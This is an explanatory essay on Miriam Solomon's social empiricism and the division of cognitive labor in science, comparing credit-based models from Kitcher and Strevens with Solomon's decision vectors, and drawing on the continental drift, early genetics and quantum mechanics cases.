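# Miriam Solomon's social empiricism: research diversity from bias and from credit

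## How scientists spread over rival theories, and why it matters

Social empiricism is a position in the philosophy of science that Miriam Solomon developed in the 1990s and set out in a 2001 book. It holds that scientific rationality belongs to communities rather than to individual scientists. To judge a community, one looks at everything that inclines its members towards one theory or another, respectable or not. One then asks how those influences are distributed across the theories that have had some success in predicting, explaining or controlling what happens.

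Solomon's social empiricism is one account of the division of cognitive labor, the philosophers' term for how a community's researchers spread over rival theories, methods or agendas. On most open questions, scientists do not all work on the favored theory, and the philosophers in this debate think this is good but disagree about its cause. Some explain the spread by competition for credit, meaning recognition for a scientific contribution and the prizes, posts and standing that come with it. Solomon explains it by many influences at once, including vivid data, ideology, pride and peer pressure.

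### The chemists of 1787

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with an invented story about chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escapes from things as they burn. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry, which explained burning by oxygen, had replaced that theory. If evidence settled the matter, there must have been a moment when the balance tipped. Suppose it came at noon on April 23, 1787. Just before noon the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. Lavoisier then performs an experiment that reverses the two figures. Once the news spreads, every rational chemist in Europe adopts Lavoisier's theory.

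Each of these chemists has done what a careful reasoner is supposed to do. But a ruler who commanded all the chemists and wanted them, as a body, to get to the truth in the end would think this a bad use of them. At 0.51 to 0.49 either theory could easily be the right one, yet nobody is working on Lavoisier's theory in the morning and nobody is working on phlogiston by the evening. The ruler would rather have a few chemists who are slower to see which theory is ahead. Kitcher calls the community in his story badly run, and even irrational, although no member of it has made a mistake.

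The exact figures do not matter much, because the same problem arises if ranges replace the two numbers, and it can arise when one theory is well ahead. Kitcher also offers two real cases. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston when only a handful of chemists still did, probably for longer than was reasonable, and so gave the theory every chance to succeed before it was abandoned for good. In the 1920s and 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit went on arguing for continental drift, Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, despite apparently rigorous proofs that no force could be large enough to move them. His side won in the 1960s. In Kitcher's view both communities were better off for having their stubborn minority, which means that a minority can be worth having even when it turns out to be wrong. Both judgments are made in hindsight, and nobody can check how either field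 would have developed without its minority.

Whether enough geologists supported drift in the 1920s depends on how good the evidence was. If the arguments against drift were strong, the few stubborn geologists who held to it were about the right number. If drift was as reasonable as its denial, the profession should have split more evenly. Anyone judging a live dispute will also have to assess the evidence, because a head count alone can't show whether a field has spread its people well.

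### Believing a theory and working on it

An obvious reply to the story is that the chemists can all believe the theory that stands at 0.51 without all working on it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan had already distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it. Pursuing a theory means doing research that applies or extends it, which a person can do while thinking the theory is probably false. The community needs its members to pursue different theories, and they can do so even if they all believe the same one.

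Kitcher accepts the distinction but denies that it solves the puzzle. Suppose a chemist wants to end up with true beliefs and gives no thought to her colleagues. Her reason for believing the likelier theory is also a reason for working on it, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. Working on the less likely theory makes sense only once she considers what everyone else is doing. If ninety-nine colleagues are already working on the likelier theory, she will add little by joining them and might add a good deal by working on the other. But she would then be working to improve the community's chance of finding the truth while somewhat reducing her own. This is a kind of altruism, which Kitcher does not think traditional accounts of rationality were meant to cover.

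Disagreement and division of labor are therefore different things, and either can occur without the other. Kitcher imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give the better odds, so everyone uses X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure. The group needs someone to try the toy models anyway, while still accepting the common estimate of the odds. Conversely, the members of a field could quarrel constantly about which theory is true while all working on the one that brings in grants. We can therefore infer little about how a field divides its work from a survey of its members' opinions, or about their opinions from a list of who works on what.

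### Kuhn's answer: shared values, different weights

Kitcher credits the problem to the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, particularly his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. In it, Kuhn names five marks of a good theory that scientists generally accept. The theory should agree with observation, be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, reach well beyond the facts it was built to explain, bring order to what would otherwise look like unconnected phenomena, and lead to new findings. These shared values do not determine which theory a scientist should choose, because each is imprecise enough that people can fairly differ over how it applies to a given case, and the five often conflict.

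Kuhn's account of the chemists differs from the story of 1787. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theory had hardly attempted, but it could not explain why metals resemble one another so much more than their ores do, as the phlogiston theory could. Each theory was more accurate in its own area, so chemists had to decide which area mattered more. According to Kuhn, they could disagree about that without breaking any rule of science. Real chemists therefore had no common figure of 0.51 to react to, and no reason to change sides at the same time.

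Kuhn's astronomical example better shows why such differences are useful. Nicolaus Copernicus put the sun at the center of the planets' motions, where Ptolemy had put the earth. Consistency counted against Copernicus, because the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and water pumps among other things, required a stationary earth. His system was simpler only in that it needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the motions, while Ptolemy's needed two. Computing a planet's position took about the same work in both systems. In accuracy, the criterion that most astronomers cared about, the two were level until Johannes Kepler drastically revised Copernicus's system more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn remarks that this gain in accuracy would never have come if neither Kepler nor anybody else had found some other reason to choose the sun-centered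 system.

According to *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, an article defending Kuhn, scientists who share values weigh them differently partly because they learn what accuracy or simplicity means from examples, and no two of them learn from quite the same ones. D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, traces the idea to 1970, when Kuhn suggested in a postscript to his best-known book that this individual variation may be essential to science. Because its members judge differently, the community spreads its risk across rival theories without anyone having to plan it.

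This explains why scientists spread over rival theories, but not how large the spread will be. The five values don't ensure that enough scientists work on the neglected theory. Kuhn thought that without binding criteria, we do well to trust the collective judgment of a trained scientific group. That is little help to someone trying to find out whether a particular group deserves that trust.

### Credit and decision vectors

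The first of the two later answers is credit. Kitcher imagines a second group of chemists who care nothing for truth and want only the prize for finding the molecule's structure. If a method works, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance falls as more people use the same method. Some chemists will therefore do better by moving to the less promising method, which gives the community the hedge that the first group failed to provide. Michael Strevens gave a related explanation in 2003, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) summarizes. It rests on the priority rule, the custom of giving all or most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Under that rule, adding to someone else's strategy brings little credit, so ambitious scientists have a reason to try something new. Both explanations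 work even if scientists agree about which theory or method is best, but they require scientists to know a good deal about each approach's chances and who else is working on it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in 2011 that real scientists know much less than this.

The other answer, Solomon's, is that scientists split because different things have influenced them, and that most of them really do favor the theory they work on. *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* (2001) describes geologists taking sides over continental drift long before the evidence was decisive. Those who accepted it had often done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence for it was found. Many who rejected it were impressed by the prestige and the mathematics of a leading British opponent. Philosophers usually call such influences biasing factors. Solomon calls them decision vectors, because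 they affect the direction of a decision. She means the term to be neutral, since she thinks a departure from unbiased thinking is in itself neither good nor bad for science. She cares instead about how the vectors are distributed across the whole community. She does not ask for equal numbers of scientists on each side, and says that an equal distribution of decision vectors is not an equal distribution of labor.

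Solomon took her first degree in natural sciences at Cambridge and wrote her doctorate at Harvard (1986) on the philosopher W. V. Quine. She taught at Temple University in Philadelphia from 1991 and has been emeritus professor there since 2024. She took about ten years to develop her argument fully. In 1992, in *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning*, she drew on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on mental shortcuts, such as judging by whatever comes most easily to mind. She argued that these shortcuts played a crucial part in geologists' eventual acceptance that continents move, and that their effect should be judged at the level of the community. She used "social empiricism" as the title of an article in 1994 and then of the book that MIT Press published in October 2001. The article on decision vectors, also published in 2001, draws about half its material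 from two 1994 papers.

Solomon's explanation of research diversity includes credit as well as bias, though summaries of the debate often present it as based on bias alone. In her account of early genetics, American and British biologists mostly took up Mendelism, which placed the control of heredity in the chromosomes. Embryologists and many biologists in continental Europe resisted, and some of them studied inheritance through the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Solomon gives several reasons for the resistance. Mendelism was little use to embryologists because it could not explain how cells with the same chromosomes come to differ. Universities in France and Germany were slow to admit a new discipline. And French researchers wanted to be heard alongside the dominant Americans and to have a chance of some special national success. This last motive is competition for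 credit, or something very close to it.

Solomon objects to models that contain only one or two causes. In *Multivariate Models of Scientific Change*, Solomon (1995) complains that philosophers are tempted to produce a theory of everything, and recommends that they follow social scientists, who routinely build models with many separate variables. Kitcher never claimed that credit alone spreads researchers out. He allows that perseverance, personal and national loyalties, and devotion to political causes may also help.

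Kitcher and Solomon differ more sharply over how far a good spread can arise without intervention. Kitcher shows that selfish motives can bring a community close to the best division of labor under some conditions, and he acknowledges that they fail under others. Solomon sees no such general tendency, in her words "no invisible hand of reason". In genetics the influences did produce a spread, and the French work on the cytoplasm later proved vital for understanding how genes are regulated. But the influences favored the Mendelian side so heavily that geneticists took many years to absorb Barbara McClintock's work on interactions between genes, and in Solomon's judgment they entirely lost some of Tracy Sonneborn's work on inheritance outside the nucleus.

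### What a judge of a research community has to do

Together, the two answers suggest three steps for a funder or institute head who wants to judge whether a field has spread its researchers well. The first is to predict how many would work on each approach if everyone went wherever the chance of recognition was best. Without that baseline, almost any spread can be attributed to ambition or to bias. The second is to list what has in fact influenced people's choices, including where they trained, which data they saw at first hand and whom they defer to. The third is to check how these influences are distributed across the approaches that have had some success, since a field can have many influences that nearly all favour the same approach.

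Explanations from bias and from credit need to be tested against each other, because the same number of scientists working on a theory is often consistent with both. Ten scientists may work on an unlikely theory because they have few competitors for the credit, or because they believe it. The difference matters because a new prize or an influx of newcomers should change what the credit-seekers work on, but may have little effect on the believers.

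Only then does it make sense to decide whether to intervene. Solomon's suggestions include grants and prizes for neglected approaches and conferences that expose people to unfamiliar results. Many of these measures are up to administrators more than individual scientists. A lopsided set of influences does not always call for them. By her account, nearly every influence on physicists in the late 1920s, from the authority of Niels Bohr's circle in Copenhagen to the intellectual climate in Germany, favored the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics over its causal rivals. Yet as far as she can tell, the rivals had no empirical success that the Copenhagen interpretation lacked, so physics probably lost nothing from the imbalance.

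## What a community of credit seekers would do

We need to know how ambition would divide researchers among approaches before we can say whether it explains the division in a field. Kitcher calculated this for chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can either take X-ray photographs or build toy models. His mathematics is short and gives definite numbers.

### The best split for the community

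Kitcher begins with what he calls a return function: the chance that a method will deliver the answer when n people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody works on the method. It rises with each new person and levels off at a ceiling p, because a method may fail however many people try it. The simplest function he considers is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where e is the constant 2.718 and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. The first few people add the most, and each later one adds less. X-rays have the ceiling p1 and toy models the lower ceiling p2, while k is the same for both. Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is simply the sum of the two methods' chances.

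A ruler with N chemists to place would keep moving them between the methods for as long as each move raised that sum. The moves stop helping once one more chemist would add the same amount to either method. This happens when the number using X-rays is

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If ln p1 − ln p2 is as large as kN or larger, everyone should use X-rays. Otherwise the community should split. A large workforce favors splitting, and so do methods that respond quickly to effort or have similar ceilings.

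Kitcher puts no numbers into this formula, but suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the ceiling is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for toy models. Then kN is 10, ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 is 0.693, and n is 10.693 / 0.2, or about 53.5. With 53 chemists on X-rays and 47 on toy models, the community has a 0.894 chance of finding the structure, compared with 0.600 if all 100 work on X-rays.

The best split is nearly even, although one method is twice as promising as the other, because thirty people are enough to bring either method to 95 percent of its ceiling. Most of the second fifty chemists would add little if they also used X-rays. If there were only seven chemists, all of them should use X-rays.

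### How a prize divides them

Now take the chemists who care only about the prize. Kitcher compares each method to a lottery. A chemist's chance of the prize is the chance that her method pays out, divided by the number of people holding tickets. Someone using X-rays will therefore switch to toy models if

p2(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p1(n) / n

The 1 is added because she would be one of the builders if she joined them. A chemist who wanted only to use the method that succeeds would compare the two methods' chances of success without dividing each by the number of people using it, and would stay with X-rays.

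When all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. The first to switch methods would have a 2.9 percent chance, so somebody switches and others follow. They stop at a split of 68 to 32, where nobody can improve their chances by switching.

| Chemists on X-rays and toy models | Chance that someone finds the structure | Each X-ray user's chance of the prize | Each builder's chance of the prize |
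|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.600 | 0.60% | none yet |
| 68 and 32 (where prize seekers settle) | 0.887 | 0.88% | 0.90% |
| 53 and 47 (best for the community) | 0.894 | 1.13% | 0.63% |

Kitcher's shortcut for the stable split is n = p1N/(p1 + p2), which gives 66.7 here. It assumes that both methods have reached their maximum chance of success, but with 32 builders, toy models are still slightly below theirs.

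The prize seekers come within 0.007 of the best possible result without anyone directing them. Too many of them still use X-rays, because each chemist considers her own chance of winning the prize and ignores what she adds to the community's chance of success. The 68th X-ray user adds less than one part in ten thousand to the community's chance. She would add more than fifteen times as much by building toy models, but her own chance of winning the prize would fall from 0.881 to 0.876 percent.

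Results this good require the weaker method to be fairly strong. If the ceilings are 0.8 and 0.1 instead, the community's best split is 60 to 40, which gives it a 0.896 chance of success. Prize seekers settle at 97 to 3 and have a 0.826 chance, not much above the 0.800 they would have if everyone worked on X-rays. Kitcher says that credit brings a community close to its best division when the two methods are nearly equally promising. A funder who finds almost nobody working on a long shot can't conclude that the field lacks ambitious people, because ambitious people would mostly avoid it too.

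### Methods that need a critical mass

The first few people do not always add the most. A method may need instruments, shared techniques and a body of known results before anyone can get far with it. Kitcher therefore tries a second return function, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling:

p(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² while n is below kN, and p(n) = p from there on

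In this formula, k is instead the fraction of the whole community that a method needs to reach its ceiling. If k is below one half, the community can bring both methods to their ceilings and should split. If k is between one half and 1, splitting may still be best, although at least one method must fall short of its ceiling. If k is 1 or more, everyone should use the better method.

In the example of the 100 chemists, with the ceilings at 0.6 and 0.3, suppose k is 0.2, so that a method needs twenty people to reach its ceiling. Any split that leaves at least twenty on each method gives the community its maximum, a 0.9 chance. One of these splits, 67 to 33, is also stable among prize seekers. But if they all start on X-rays, they will never reach it, because a chemist who leaves alone has a 0.22 percent chance of the prize, against 0.6 percent if she stays. This is true even though everybody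 would have a chance of about 0.9 percent at 67 to 33.

With twenty chemists and the same k, a method needs only four people, and someone who leaves alone raises her chance from 3 percent to 4.7. The larger the community, the less one person can do for a neglected method, so self-interest can leave everyone in a big field working on X-rays, just as the high-minded chemists did.

Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move the whole group to the new method at once. Five chemists who move together in the community of 100 each have a 0.94 percent chance of the prize. The next person to join them has a better chance, and others follow until the community reaches a 67 to 33 split. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can make a community more flexible. It will do so only if some director sees the opening and cares enough about the prize to take it.

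### From methods to theories

The chemists of 1787 were choosing between theories, which is a harder case, because a theory can look better after more work and still be false. Kitcher simplifies it heavily. One of the two theories is true, with probabilities q1 and q2 that everyone agrees on, and only a true theory can overcome all its current problems. If the whole community works on the true theory, it gains a value u1. If the whole community works on the false one, it loses as much. If it splits and one theory overcomes its problems while the other does not, the dispute is over and the community gains a smaller value, u2. Let p be the chance that the true theory, given enough people, does overcome its problems. Splitting is then better than backing the favorite whenever

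p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1

When q1 is 0.51 and q2 is 0.49, they differ by only 0.02. Even if the true theory has no better than an even chance of solving its problems, splitting is better as long as u2 is more than 1/25 of u1.

The desire for credit can produce this split too. Kitcher supposes that each chemist wants to be remembered as an early champion of the theory that wins. If the community starts out divided, with enough people on each side, it settles at a stable split in proportion to the probabilities, here 51 to 49, but the chemists in the story were never divided.

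### What the priority rule adds

Too many of Kitcher's prize seekers chose X-rays because latecomers took a full share of the prize while adding almost nothing. An obvious fix is to reward people for what they add. In the first worked case, this would bring the chemists to 53 and 47, the best split for the community, because each would go wherever one more person made the most difference. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats reward systems in science as ways to allocate effort. One system he examines, which he calls Marge, rewards marginal contribution this way, but he argues that the priority rule usually does better.

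As Strevens defines it, the priority rule takes no account of effort or talent, and it looks harsh, since someone who finishes a week late gets nothing. Strevens defends it on the grounds that the first discovery of a fact usually brings nearly all the benefit. In some other undertakings every success counts, as when two teams each dig a well and the village gets two wells. In science, people in the weaker of two programs are therefore useful mainly if the stronger one fails. If their reward depended only on their own program's chances, they would be rewarded partly for discoveries that someone else would have made anyway. Under the priority rule, researchers must allow for the chance that the other program succeeds first, so fewer join the weaker one. Kitcher had set this problem aside by assuming that two methods never both succeed.

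Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* gives success functions that can be used to calculate the size of the effect. The stronger program succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) if n people work on it, and the weaker one with probability m/(m + 50) if m people do. Only one success is needed. With 100 scientists, the best split puts 70 in the stronger program and 30 in the weaker, for a 0.922 chance that at least one succeeds. Rewarding scientists by contribution would lead about 39 to join the stronger program and 61 the weaker, for a 0.908 chance, which is no better than the 0.909 from putting everyone in the stronger program.

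How far the priority rule corrects this depends on which program tends to finish first when both succeed. If the stronger program finishes first nine times in ten, the scientists settle near 68 and 32, almost the best split. If each program is equally likely to be first, they reach only about 43 and 57. If the stronger program always finishes first, they overshoot to about 82 and 18. The rule therefore moves the scientists in the right direction but doesn't guarantee the best split. With these functions, the choice among these splits makes little difference, since the best and worst of them differ by less than 0.02.

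Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the priority rule can fail and considered several possible causes of herding, in which one program ends up with far more people than it should have. The claim that the first discovery brings all the benefit has a different weakness. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, points out that this can be true only if the finding would hold up when someone repeated the experiment, and many findings do not. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen reproduced 11 percent of the 53 landmark cancer papers they tested, and the figure in a large psychology project was about 39 percent. The rule also discourages people from checking findings, so a field could spread its people sensibly over new projects and still have far too few repeating old ones.

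### What the chemists would have to know

Kitcher grants that his prize seekers know more about the methods and about one another than real scientists do, but he compares this idealization to the usual practice in philosophy of science of replacing rough judgments with exact probabilities. Real scientists have a sense that too many people are using a method, or that a method will make no progress without more people. His reply is fair if this rough knowledge divides scientists among the methods in roughly the same way as exact knowledge would.

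Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this with a computer simulation in which 500 scientists chose between an easier and a harder project. Both projects had the same ceiling and the same payoff, and the scientists earned credit for their marginal contribution. When they could see what everyone else was doing, most chose the harder project, which was the right choice because the easier one needed fewer people. Muldoon and Weisberg then scattered the scientists over a surface where distance represented difficulty of communication, and let each see only the colleagues within a certain radius. A radius of about 24 units included everyone. At 12 units or less, most of the scientists worked on the easier project, and below 7 units, none worked on the harder one. Each saw only a few people on the easier project and so overestimated what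 one more would add.

Disagreement about the projects' prospects did less harm. When the scientists could see what everyone was working on but disagreed about how easy each project was, with the average opinion correct, at most 7 percent ended up on the wrong project if the two were similar, and nearly 12 percent if one was much easier. This suggests that a good first step in judging a real field is to find out how well its members know what the others are working on.

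The simulation makes the severe assumption that scientists act as if the colleagues they can't see do not exist. Real scientists could make estimates about them. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that this would help much, because people mostly know others who work on the same things, and few know how large their field is. They also expect the priority rule to make matters worse, because it draws people to the more promising project, where scientists with poor information already crowd.

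Scientists may also doubt that they will get the credit they earn. In Rubin and Schneider's simulations, news of a discovery travels through a network of acquaintances, and when two people make the same discovery, the better connected one usually gets the credit. The simulated scientists choose a program partly by how often members of their own social group have recently received credit there. A community that starts at the ideal 70 to 30 split soon drifts away from it.

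In all these accounts, scientists choose what to work on. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, shows that credit can shape a field even if nobody calculates how to earn it. In her simulation, laboratories earn credit, old ones close, and the most successful train the students who start new ones. Risky laboratories usually fail, but the few that succeed earn so much credit that their students can take over the field. This happens only if the students inherit their teacher's success. When they have to find a winning idea of their own, selection tends to favor cautious laboratories, whose methods are easier to pass on. A field may therefore be cautious because of who trained whom, and a new prize aimed at individual choices might do little to change that.

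### Perseverance, loyalty and political causes

Kitcher calls human ambition "only the beginning of the story", since perseverance, loyalties and political causes may help too. His equations leave these out, so Solomon's complaint about missing causes is fair to that extent.

The equations can still show what loyalty would change. Suppose that in the first worked case fifteen of the 100 chemists would build toy models whatever their chance of the prize. The number of builders stays at 32, because the loyal fifteen lower the others' chance of winning with toy models, and fifteen people who would otherwise have built them do better with X-rays. Loyalty adds to the total only when more than 32 chemists are loyal. An observer who counted 32 builders could not tell whether any of them were loyal, and might count the same number if the chemists had kept to the method they learned as students. Where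 a method needs a critical mass, a few loyal people matter much more. In the community of 100 that was stuck on X-rays, three chemists who built toy models regardless of the prize would be enough for the next prize seeker to join them, and others would follow until the community reached 67 to 33.

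## Decision vectors: listing what moves scientists' choices

Counting the scientists who work on each theory doesn't show which of them are motivated by loyalty and which by ambition, so anyone judging a field needs a list of what influenced scientists' choices. Solomon calls these influences decision vectors. Almost anything can be one if it makes a scientist more likely to take one side, including a vivid chart of the seafloor, a teacher's opinion, a grant from plant breeders or a dislike of communism.

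Solomon deliberately took the word "vector" from physics because she wants to study influences as causes, whether or not they are also good reasons. Her approach opposes an old tradition. In 1620 Francis Bacon urged his readers to cleanse their minds of "idols", the biases and dogmas that distort thinking, and Solomon believes that teachers of critical thinking still give much the same advice. Someone who calls an influence a "biasing factor" has condemned it before finding out what it did. Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, illustrate her point with the desire for fame, which can drive a scientist to higher standards or to fraud.

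Jedlička (2021) explains in *Solomonové koncepce vektorů, její kontext a význam* that the older terms were also too narrow. "Social factors" leaves out the quirks of individual minds, and "values" leaves out mental shortcuts and funding. Philosophers had often trusted "cold" thinking and blamed scientists' mistakes on "hot" motives such as pride. Solomon rejected this division because people with no motive at all still notice what confirms their opinions, cling to beliefs they no longer have grounds for, and draw bad analogies.

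Solomon has since made at least one exception to her neutrality. In her later work on medicine, she argues that industry funding only does harm, because companies publish selectively, report the same good results repeatedly and test new drugs against placebos instead of the best existing treatment. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín replied that every funding source influences research, and that public funders, for example, favor behavioral studies and disease prevention. Jedlička reads the exception as a retreat from neutrality, but it need not be one if "neutral" means only that we should examine an influence's effects before judging it.

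### Influences that work through evidence

Solomon divides decision vectors into two classes. A vector is empirical if it leads a scientist to prefer a theory through some empirical success of that theory. All other causes of preference are non-empirical. The empirical class includes a good deal of lopsided reasoning. A geologist who prefers a theory because its data are striking may be neglecting better data elsewhere, but the vector is still empirical because it works through data that support the theory.

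Her standard example is salience, the power of some information to grab attention. When new evidence that continents move arrived in the 1960s, supporters of the idea invited prominent geologists to international conferences, known as roadshows, and presented the evidence with vivid visuals. Availability, the ease with which something comes to mind, favored drift among geologists who had done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere, since they could recall evidence that their northern colleagues had to read about.

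Scientists also give extra weight to their own data and problems. The British geologist Arthur Holmes worked on radioactivity, which heats the earth from within, and drift appealed to him partly because it offered a way for that heat to escape. The same attachment could also lead scientists to resist drift. Solomon names Maurice Ewing, James Heirtzler, Xavier Le Pichon and J. Lamar Worzel among those who did so when their own results seemed at first to count against it.

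Traditional philosophers would also approve of the remaining empirical vector on her list, success in predicting something new. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson worked out which way the seafloor should slip along the faults that cut across mid-ocean ridges if the floor was spreading. It was the opposite of what geologists would have expected from the offset of the ridges. Two years later Lynn Sykes confirmed his prediction from earthquake records.

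According to Solomon, empirical vectors always lead scientists towards some success, but usually less than they could have had. Holmes's interest in heat led him to a theory with real successes, but it gave him no reason to weigh the objections to drift fairly.

### Ideology, pride and other non-empirical influences

Early genetics offers several examples of ideology as a decision vector. Mendelism suited eugenicists in Britain and the United States, who wanted heredity to be hard to alter. William Castle's *Genetics and Eugenics* was the most widely used genetics textbook from 1916 to the early 1930s. Some biologists also liked the idea that the nucleus rules the rest of the cell, which resembled the way they thought society was ordered. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the idea that the environment can change heredity fitted better with Marxism.

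Money, institutions and personal skill influenced scientists in this case, as well as ideas. In Jedlička's summary of Solomon's account, the leading American Mendelian, Thomas Hunt Morgan, was a skilled negotiator with strong support from Columbia University. He raised money from plant and animal breeders who hoped for commercial results, and American universities were expanding, so they had room for a new discipline. These advantages made it easier to begin a career in Mendelism without making the theory more likely to be true.

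Physicists' reactions to David Bohm's causal version of quantum mechanics in the 1950s show how many non-empirical vectors can act on one decision. Bohm's version was satisfactory, and earlier critics of the Copenhagen interpretation had failed to produce one. Drawing on the historian and philosopher of physics James Cushing, Solomon reports that Wolfgang Pauli dismissed the theory on religious grounds, while Albert Einstein rejected it because it let distant events affect one another instantly. Anti-communist feeling also counted against it, since communists favored causal theories. Many physicists wanted the question of interpretation to stay settled, a motive Solomon calls conservativeness.

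Radicalism is the opposite preference, for theories that overturn what people believe. Competitiveness motivated the French biologists who resisted Mendelism, and deference to authority motivated the geologists who followed continental drift's leading British opponent. Peer pressure later helped persuade geologists to accept drift, once opinion was shifting in its favor. Pride makes scientists reluctant to change their minds, so the case for a new theory has to outweigh that reluctance as well as the old evidence.

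Elegance and simplicity are also on the list, although many scientists would call them good reasons. The physicist Paul Dirac held that beautiful equations mattered more than an immediate fit with experiment, and simplicity drew some astronomers to Copernicus's system. Rolin and Wray say that consistency is non-empirical too, because it is a demand we make of our theories. Two of Kuhn's five marks of a good theory are therefore in the same class as pride and peer pressure. Solomon classifies influences only by whether they work through a theory's success in dealing with the world, so she does not imply that they are equally respectable.

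### The psychology of mental shortcuts

Salience and availability come from Tversky and Kahneman, who studied how people judge frequencies and probabilities without calculating them. In one experiment, published in 1973, they played people recordings of 39 names. Some listeners heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. One group then wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others. A second group of 99 people had to decide whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

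The listeners seem to have judged the number of names by how easily they came to mind. This shortcut is sensible most of the time, because we usually remember common things more easily than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes things memorable, as fame did here. A geologist who judges the amount of evidence for drift by how much he can easily recall will make the same mistake if he has spent years among the rocks that support it.

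Representativeness, the third shortcut in Solomon's account, is judging how likely something is to belong to a category, or to result from a certain process, by how closely it resembles one's idea of the typical case. People who use it tend to neglect other relevant information, such as how common the category is.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1974 that such shortcuts are economical and usually effective, but most of the research that followed focused on errors. From the early 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that this focus was unfair, because a fast rule that uses little information can be the rational choice in the right surroundings, and because many of the laboratory tasks had little to do with real decisions. Jedlička notes that researchers on judgment were themselves biased. A 1984 survey found that they cited studies showing poor reasoning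 much more often than studies showing good reasoning, although journals had published both at the same rate.

The basic findings have held up fairly well. Mayiwar and colleagues repeated nine of the 1972 experiments on representativeness and obtained most of the original results. The explanations for the findings are less secure. In another of the 1973 experiments, people judged how often letters appear at the start of a word, and Tversky and Kahneman attributed their mistakes to availability. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer retested this in German in 1998 and found that people's estimates rose with the true frequencies, but by too little, and that availability did not explain the pattern.

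Solomon can accept much of Gigerenzer's view, since she also judges a shortcut by its results. Applying the laboratory findings to geologists is harder to defend. She noted in 1992 that scientists use statistics and work in groups, which corrects some errors and allows others. The experiments make it plausible that memorable data swayed geologists, but Solomon depends on the historical record to show that such data swayed any particular geologist.

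### Why the classes depend on the facts

Wegener was misled by a resemblance between continents and icebergs. He thought of both as masses of lighter material floating in something denser. The comparison was partly right, since continents do rest on denser rock. But icebergs can move because water gives way, and Wegener's opponents were correct that continents could not push through the rigid ocean floor. In the theory geologists accepted in the 1960s, continents move with the seafloor around them.

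Nobody could have predicted from the psychology of resemblance alone which part of the comparison would hold. Whether judging by resemblance leads scientists to successful theories depends on the subject and on which resemblances they notice, so we have to learn from experience how to classify this kind of judgment.

Simplicity is another example. Solomon counts it as non-empirical, but if simple theories turned out to be generally more successful than complicated ones, preferring simplicity would be a way of preferring successful theories, and it would count as empirical.

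This would be difficult to test. Someone would have to collect many past disputes and ask judges who did not know the outcome which theory was simpler. The judges would also have to agree on what simplicity is, which is hard when a system such as Copernicus's is simpler than its rival in only one respect. And textbook writers often simplify theories after they win. Until someone runs such a test, putting simplicity in either class is provisional.

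### Finding vectors in the historical record

Most of Solomon's vectors come from historical narratives, in which historians use letters, memoirs and publications to find out where a scientist worked and whom he listened to. For example, she cites the historian Homer LeGrand's report that a lecture on the origin of mountains, by the president of the Geological Society of London, particularly influenced Holmes. Holmes later argued for continental drift in a 1944 textbook, which became the standard English-language text outside the United States. The young British scientists who later did much of the work on plate tectonics learned geology from it.

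Narratives can also include fairly remote influences. Solomon lists the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle* among the causes of Charles Darwin's acceptance of evolution by natural selection. Long arguments at close quarters with a devout man plausibly had some effect on Darwin, but it is hard to say how large the effect was, or whether he would have reached another conclusion on a different ship. The historian also knows the outcome, and if Darwin had kept his faith, might have used the same captain to explain why.

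Comparing many scientists helps show which factors influenced their choices. If fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere inclined geologists towards continental drift, those who had done it should have accepted drift more often than otherwise similar geologists who had not. The most ambitious such comparison is *Born to Rebel* (1996) by the historian of science Frank Sulloway. He recorded the positions of several thousand scientists in 28 scientific revolutions, along with facts about their families and lives, and looked for differences between supporters and opponents of each new theory. He found that laterborn scientists were about twice as likely as firstborns to support the radical theory.

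Sulloway's explanation is that the eldest child tends to side with the parents and defend the existing order, while younger children have to find other ways to get attention and become more open to new ideas. Darwin, the fifth of six children, fits this pattern, but Kepler and Lavoisier, both eldest children, do not. A tendency of this size allows many exceptions.

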